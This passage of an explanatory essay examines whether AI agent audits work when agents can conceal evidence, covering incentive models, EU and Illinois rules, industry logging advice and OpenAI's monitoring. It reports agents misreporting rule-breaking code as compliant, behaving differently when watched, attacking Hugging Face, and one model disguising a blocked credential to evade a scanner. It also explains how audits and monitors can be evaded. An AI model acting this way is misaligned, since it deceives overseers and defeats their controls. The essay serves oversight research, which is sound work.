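The survival rate in this example is fixed, but the economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden let the agent influence it in NBER working paper 35878 (October 2026). Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* describes their model. A provider sets the agent's objective and chooses when to inspect its actions. The agent can take an authorised or unauthorised path, and can spend effort making an unauthorised action harder to detect. More inspection deters some types of agent but gives those that still break the rules a stronger incentive to conceal what they did.

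This example of how that can happen uses invented numbers, not the paper's. The penalty is still 100, but an agent can now spend effort worth 8 to cut the evidence's chance of survival from 100% to 30%. One agent gains 12 from a violation and another gains 30.

| | Audit rate of 10% | Audit rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of an open violation | 10 | 20 |
| Expected cost of a concealed violation | 8 + 3 = 11 | 8 + 6 = 14 |
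| Agent that gains 12 | Violates openly | Doesn't violate |
| Agent that gains 30 | Violates openly | Violates and conceals it |
| Chance of catching each violation | 10% | 6% |

Doubling the audit rate deters the first agent but makes concealment worthwhile for the second. The number of violations falls by half, while the number the operator can expect to catch falls by 70%. An operator that counted only the violations it caught would overestimate the audits' effect.

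If the agent can't reach the record, it gains nothing by trying to erase it. At an audit rate of 20%, the second agent would then violate openly, with a 20% chance of getting caught. Any audit rate above 30% would deter it.

Gans and Holden find that even infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent in their model if evidence survives attempts at concealment, the agent doesn't learn before it acts which actions the provider will inspect, and the provider can build strong enough penalties into the agent's objective. If an agent can erase all the evidence easily enough, larger penalties alone can't guarantee detection.

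A drop copy helps preserve evidence of the actions it captures. It also helps keep the choice of audits secret, because an operator that has recorded everything can pick the sample after the agent has acted, so the agent can't find out in advance what will be audited. This matters because, according to *Truthgate*, models can tell when they are being evaluated and can behave differently when they believe someone is watching.

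Agents can still disguise a violation within an action that the recorder copies perfectly. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment on cheating in coding tasks, with every action recorded outside the agents' reach. The agents described rule-breaking code as compliant in 22% of their reports and disguised a special case as a general rule in 33% of their solutions. The recorder preserved all the evidence, but a reader had to understand the code to recognise it. Keeping the file intact is therefore not enough for evidence to count as surviving in the Gans and Holden model.

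*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) presents a separate model of the Hugging Face incident, which also implies that a more credible check on where results came from gives agents a stronger incentive to tamper with the evidence. The paper suggests responding with honeytokens rather than ending audits. Honeytokens are pieces of false information, planted where an intruder might use them, that alert defenders when used. Agents that expect such traps may be more cautious, but the paper assumes the chance of detection is known, and real agents may misjudge it.

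Gans and Holden also consider reducing the benefit of a violation. An agent that gets credit only for completing a task earns nothing by stopping when the task is impossible. If the worst consequence of cheating is also to earn nothing, an unauthorised attempt can look better than stopping. Before the attack on Hugging Face, many of OpenAI's agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible, so this part of the model seems especially relevant. The remedy is to give credit for stopping or disclosing the problem. Neither this remedy nor the rest of the model has been tested in a working company.

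### What a penalty means

A language model has no money to lose. In the Gans and Holden model, the penalty is part of the objective that the provider sets. For a real agent, that would mostly mean training in which the developer gives runs a lower score if they contain a violation. The online shop can't impose this kind of penalty because it rents its model and doesn't train it. A developer can, but only for violations it detects, so it risks training the model towards those it misses.

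An operator can restrict an agent that breaks the rules. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) models this as a choice between preserving the agent's access and imposing a restriction, such as retraining it or revoking its permissions. The operator reviews tasks in blocks and restricts the agent if any task in the block gives a particular warning signal. In one version, each task by an agent that breaks the rules has a 40% chance of giving that signal. The largest one-time gain, g, that this can deter is:

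g = δⁿ × [1 − (3/5)ⁿ] × L

Here n is the number of tasks in the block, L is the agent's loss from the restriction, and δ (delta) is the weight the agent gives to each period compared with the one before. If δ is 0.9, reviewing after one task deters misconduct that gains the agent up to 36% of L. Reviewing after three tasks raises this to 57%, because the operator has more chances to see the signal. After ten tasks it falls to 35%, because the penalty comes so late that the agent gives it little weight. Storing a perfect record for years doesn't help with this kind of deterrence if nobody reviews it for months.

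It isn't clear whether an AI agent gives the future any weight. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that an agent whose behaviour depends on its tenure, memory and role acts as if it discounts the future, but doesn't claim that the model itself values continuing to run. An agent that starts each task with no memory of the last may have nothing to lose from a restriction next week, unless its training makes it act as though it has something to lose.

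Stating the rule may sometimes work better than threatening a penalty. In the coding experiment from *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, one sentence that stated the norm eliminated cheating in every model, with or without pressure to succeed. An agent with more at stake than a coding task might not respond as well.

No penalty would have deterred the shop's agent, because it didn't choose to break a rule. Deterrence can prevent only violations that an agent chooses, so it can't replace limits and checks on what the agent may do.

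The model fits developers and operators better. A company can lose money and customers, and its managers can weigh those losses against the benefit of hiding an incident. *Audit Evasion*, a study of inspections, starts from the observation that organisations sometimes discover a harmful problem and would rather hide it than fix it. If the company also runs its own log, deterring it requires a witness or a copy held by someone else.

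Penalties can't directly deter honest mistakes, but they can give a company a reason to spend more on preventing them. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of trading directly on exchanges. The penalty was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost on the trades. Even losses don't always lead to better controls. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live quotes. The firm fixed that fault but didn't broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders, and its order router failed ten months later.

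## Who requires such records today, and who keeps them?

The SEC could penalise Knight because its market access rule already applied to brokers, and Rule 17a-4 is just as specific about brokers' records. The laws on AI are vaguer. The European Union's AI Act and an act that Illinois adopted in July 2026 cover related matters, but neither would require the online shop to keep a drop copy. Advisory documents give more detailed instructions on agent logs, and AI developers largely decide how to store their own agents' traces.

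Four questions help compare such different documents: Must somebody log the agent's actions? Must the log be out of the agent's reach? Must it be unchangeable? May an outsider check it?

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the Act defines mostly by their use. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. An agent that tidies a shop's customer table almost certainly falls in neither group, even if it can delete the whole table.

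The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The log must capture events that help people notice when the system becomes a risk or changes substantially, monitor it after it goes on sale, and monitor it in use. The article doesn't define an event, and it lists minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result.

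No such list exists for an agent. Suppose a company uses one to screen 1,000 job applications, and the agent writes a filter that wrongly rejects everyone with a gap in their employment. A log of the run's start, end and outcome might satisfy a lenient reading of Article 12. A stricter reading could require the exact filter, because nobody could identify the risk without it.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors falls short of Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, bad delegation or oversight that nobody properly carried out, and ordinary logs don't record these. The paper's interpretation of Article 12 is generous, given how short the article is, but a drop copy would have the gap it describes. The copy could contain a recruiter's click on "approve"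 without showing whether she had looked at the rejected applications.

Both the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it, must keep logs. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep any automatically generated logs that they control for "at least six months", which would have been long enough for the Medicare incident. Providers have a similar duty under Article 16, which refers to Article 19 for the details, according to the July 2026 text reproduced in *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

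The condition about control matters because many companies rent their agents. If the vendor holds the log, the deployer may have nothing to keep and has to rely on the vendor. The duty also covers only logs that the high-risk system itself generates. In the shop, only the database's log had the count of 1,204. On a natural reading, a database that an agent merely connects to isn't part of the AI system, so a company could apparently comply by keeping the agent's less informative log and deleting the database's log after a week.

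Articles 12 and 26 don't mention tampering, write-once storage or any separation between the log and the system that writes it. A deployer could therefore keep its six months of logs in an ordinary file that the agent can edit. If the agent did edit the file, a regulator might argue that the deployer hadn't kept the log the system generated, but the regulator would first have to discover the change.

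Under *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities* (ai-act-law.eu), a provider must give an authority access to logs on a "reasoned request", though again only to logs under the provider's control. Deployers must also cooperate with the authorities. These provisions don't give the rejected job applicant access to the logs, and they don't require fingerprints or a witness that would expose an edited log.

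The six-month duty lets a deployer of a high-risk system use the privacy-law exception for legally required records, which the shop can't use. The deployer may still have to erase personal data on request, because Article 26 lets other laws, particularly data protection law, override the six months. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

In 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I.

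### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois requires an outside audit but not a log. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to add a yearly independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The audits apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each company must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. From January 2028, each company must also hire an auditor every year to check that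 it has complied. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* doesn't require anyone to log what agents do, and its rules for developers don't mention tampering with logs. The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, which could well include agents' traces, but only if the developer kept them.

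A large developer can still create a binding duty for itself. The Act penalises large developers that don't follow their own frameworks, so a developer that promised in its framework to keep a record of every agent action in write-once storage for a year would have to do it. The framework must cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, so a promise about logs would fit there. But the same penalty gives developers a reason to promise as little as possible.

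The penalty is small, though, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Even for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Developers may also restrict what the auditor writes down, copies or takes away, and may insist that she read the material on their premises. These limits are a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, but they make tampering harder to detect. Suppose an auditor in 2028 finds 4 million records in a developer's log. If she takes away that count and the latest fingerprint, her successor can check a year later that the first 4 million records haven't changed. Without them, the successor could be reading a rewritten log and not know it.

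The auditor's report offers a way around this. It has to describe the information she reviewed, and the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state. If the auditor included the count and fingerprint, every reader would have a copy of them that could later be compared with the log. A fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the records in a large log, so the developer would have little reason to redact it.

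The Act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that falsified its logs might therefore trigger a report. But the 72 hours begin only when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. A company with poor logs may learn late or not at all, so this rule slightly favours companies that record less.

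### Advice on agent logs

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is an agreement among researchers and has no legal force. Its companion report on agents makes auditability one of ten principles, meaning that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both during a run and afterwards. Bengio and colleagues would have the agent's developer build the logging, the deployer set up tamper-evidence and protect the log, and whoever coordinates several agents keep their records consistent. The shop would have the hardest of these jobs, and it probably knows the least about how to do it.

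Their claim that regulators are converging on tamper-evident audit trails seems too strong. The documents they quote in support include the OECD's principles on traceability, a Chinese framework's instruction to "maintain operational logs for large model services", Chinese security advice on open-source agents, and Article 12 of the AI Act. These all concern record-keeping, but none of the quoted passages mentions tamper-evidence. In the companion report, the examples of tamper-evidence come from companies. IBM proposes tying every agent action to a cryptographic chain of evidence, and Alibaba Cloud keeps a tamper-evident log of changes to agents' credentials. The regulators do seem to agree that logging should be automatic.

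According to the same report, Google advises operators to log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and, where feasible, the reasoning, and to secure the log separately. The report also describes OpenAI's proposal for an "action ledger", which would let users review what an agent did without having to approve each step. The developer at the shop might have noticed an odd delete command in such a ledger.

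The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on the narrower problem of whose name goes in the log. It launched an initiative on agent standards in 2026. Bengio and colleagues also quote NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence as arguing that getting the benefits of agents requires understanding how identification, authentication and authorisation apply to them. China's internet regulator wants a central platform where people can look up who developed an agent, how it runs and whether it has been certified.

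Some companies haven't waited for the standards. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs the web requests it sends, so a website can verify that a request came from the agent. A site that stores the signed request has a record that names the agent and that neither the agent nor OpenAI controls. In this respect, the record is more like an exchange's drop copy than the records most of the guidance describes. But the site doesn't have to keep the request or send anyone a copy, and the signature doesn't cover what the agent does on its own machine.

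OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten main risks of agentic applications. Its recommendations for failures that pass from agent to agent include limiting in advance how far the damage can spread and checking every sensitive tool call against a written rule. These are controls rather than records, like a row limit on the shop's deletions.

The most practical advice comes from AWS, which sells tools for keeping such records. It classes the risk of running agents without structured logs and audit trails as "High", and it tells customers to log successful operations as well as errors. A log of errors alone would have missed the damaging command in the shop, because that command succeeded. AWS says each entry should hold the time, the trace, the agent, the session, the type of operation, the reason for the decision and the outcome. The list leaves out the exact parameters,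 so an entry that followed it could read "database deletion, to remove test rows, success", which is no better than the agent's own summary.

AWS also recommends using CloudTrail, its service for recording calls to AWS systems, alongside the agent's logs. The agent doesn't write the CloudTrail record, so a customer who keeps both can reconcile them, at least for actions inside AWS. AWS suggests keeping "operational" logs for 90 days. In Europe, a company that put a high-risk agent's log in that category and kept it for only 90 days would generally be in breach of Article 26 once the duty applies.

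### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI has published a good deal about how it reads its agents' traces. Before the Hugging Face incident, it was using its GPT-5.4 model to review the coding agents its staff use. According to AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*, the system rated each run within 30 minutes of its end and reviewed tens of millions of runs in about five months. OpenAI wanted to eventually block bad actions before they happened.

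This arrangement became less useful once runs lasted for days, because a review at the end comes far too late. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that earlier tests hadn't caught, and OpenAI paused access. In one case, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, so the model disguised the credential and tried again. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but together they evaded a security control.

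OpenAI's new monitor therefore reads the whole run so far instead of judging one action at a time. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent should continue. This requires records that link all the steps of a task, which is a practical reason to add the linking identifier that many logs lack. Leaving the decision to the user is a weaker part of the design, because the user is also the person waiting for the work. In the credential case, the model said openly in its reasoning and comments that it was getting around the scanner, so reading the reasoning would have revealed the workaround.

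To test the monitor, OpenAI re-created a few situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model again. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The model didn't necessarily misbehave the same way again, partly through chance and partly because OpenAI couldn't re-create the situations exactly. A complete record of the original runs allows a cleaner test of whether a monitor would have raised an alarm, because the recorded actions are fixed. However, it can't show what the agent would have done after a pause.

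Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after the break-in, OpenAI began checking more closely which tools its agents use and what they do with them, and scrutinizing their chain of thought much more. OpenAI also used a two-week pause in some of its training to extend its monitoring systems to more of its work. It is putting significantly more computing power into reading chains of thought, even though it found that its newer models' reasoning reveals less.

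The most useful change may be a time limit. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that a flagged process now stops unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In June, the run continued after staff had looked into an alert. In 30 minutes, an agent could still take 180 more actions at one every ten seconds, or 9,000 at five a second.

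OpenAI's July post doesn't explain where the company keeps its agents' traces or whether the agents can access them. It doesn't mention write-once storage or use the term "drop copy". Companies often keep security details private, so OpenAI may have strong protections it chose not to describe. But a reader can't tell from the post whether the monitor reads an independent copy or a file the agent could have edited.

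Outsiders have checked OpenAI's records only on terms that OpenAI agreed to. According to METR (2026), OpenAI set the investigation of the Hugging Face attack to cover 26 June to 13 July, which left out the earlier signs that one of its teams noticed in late May. Redwood Research adds that the investigators didn't see OpenAI's own report before it came out and weren't asked to confirm its claims. The public therefore has two accounts that depend heavily on the same company's records. METR estimates that the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, which few customers or regulators could expect to receive.

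### The four questions answered

The table covers the documents that are specific enough to answer these questions. "Not stated" means the text doesn't mention the point, which doesn't imply that the practice is forbidden or absent.

| Rule or practice | Binding? | Must somebody log actions? | Out of the agent's reach? | Unchangeable? | May an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 21 and 26 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028, for high-risk systems | Relevant events, not every action | Not stated | Not stated | Authorities, on a reasoned request |
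| Illinois act | Yes, with audits of large developers from January 2028 | No | Not stated | Not stated | A yearly auditor, whom the developer may stop from copying |
| Singapore Consensus (Bengio and colleagues) | No | Yes | Deployers should protect the log | Tamper-evident | Authorised parties |
| AWS's advice | No | Yes | Partly, through a second record in CloudTrail | Yes, in write-once storage | Not stated |
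| OpenAI's July 2026 post | No, it describes the company's own practice | A monitor reads whole runs | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Neither law requires keeping the log out of the agent's reach, an omission that is easier to understand for older kinds of AI. A system that only scores loan applications has no tools to reach its own log, so a rule about who can edit the log would be aimed at the staff. An agent with a command line and somebody's credentials can often reach the file, so it needs more than the rule that was adequate for the scoring system.

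Companies can do more than the law requires, but few have published evidence that they do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources from 2023 to 2026, found few documented deployments that reliably ensured every important action could be traced to a person, stayed within what that person had delegated and could be challenged afterwards. Undocumented ones may exist, particularly in banks, which have kept protected records for decades and rarely publish how.
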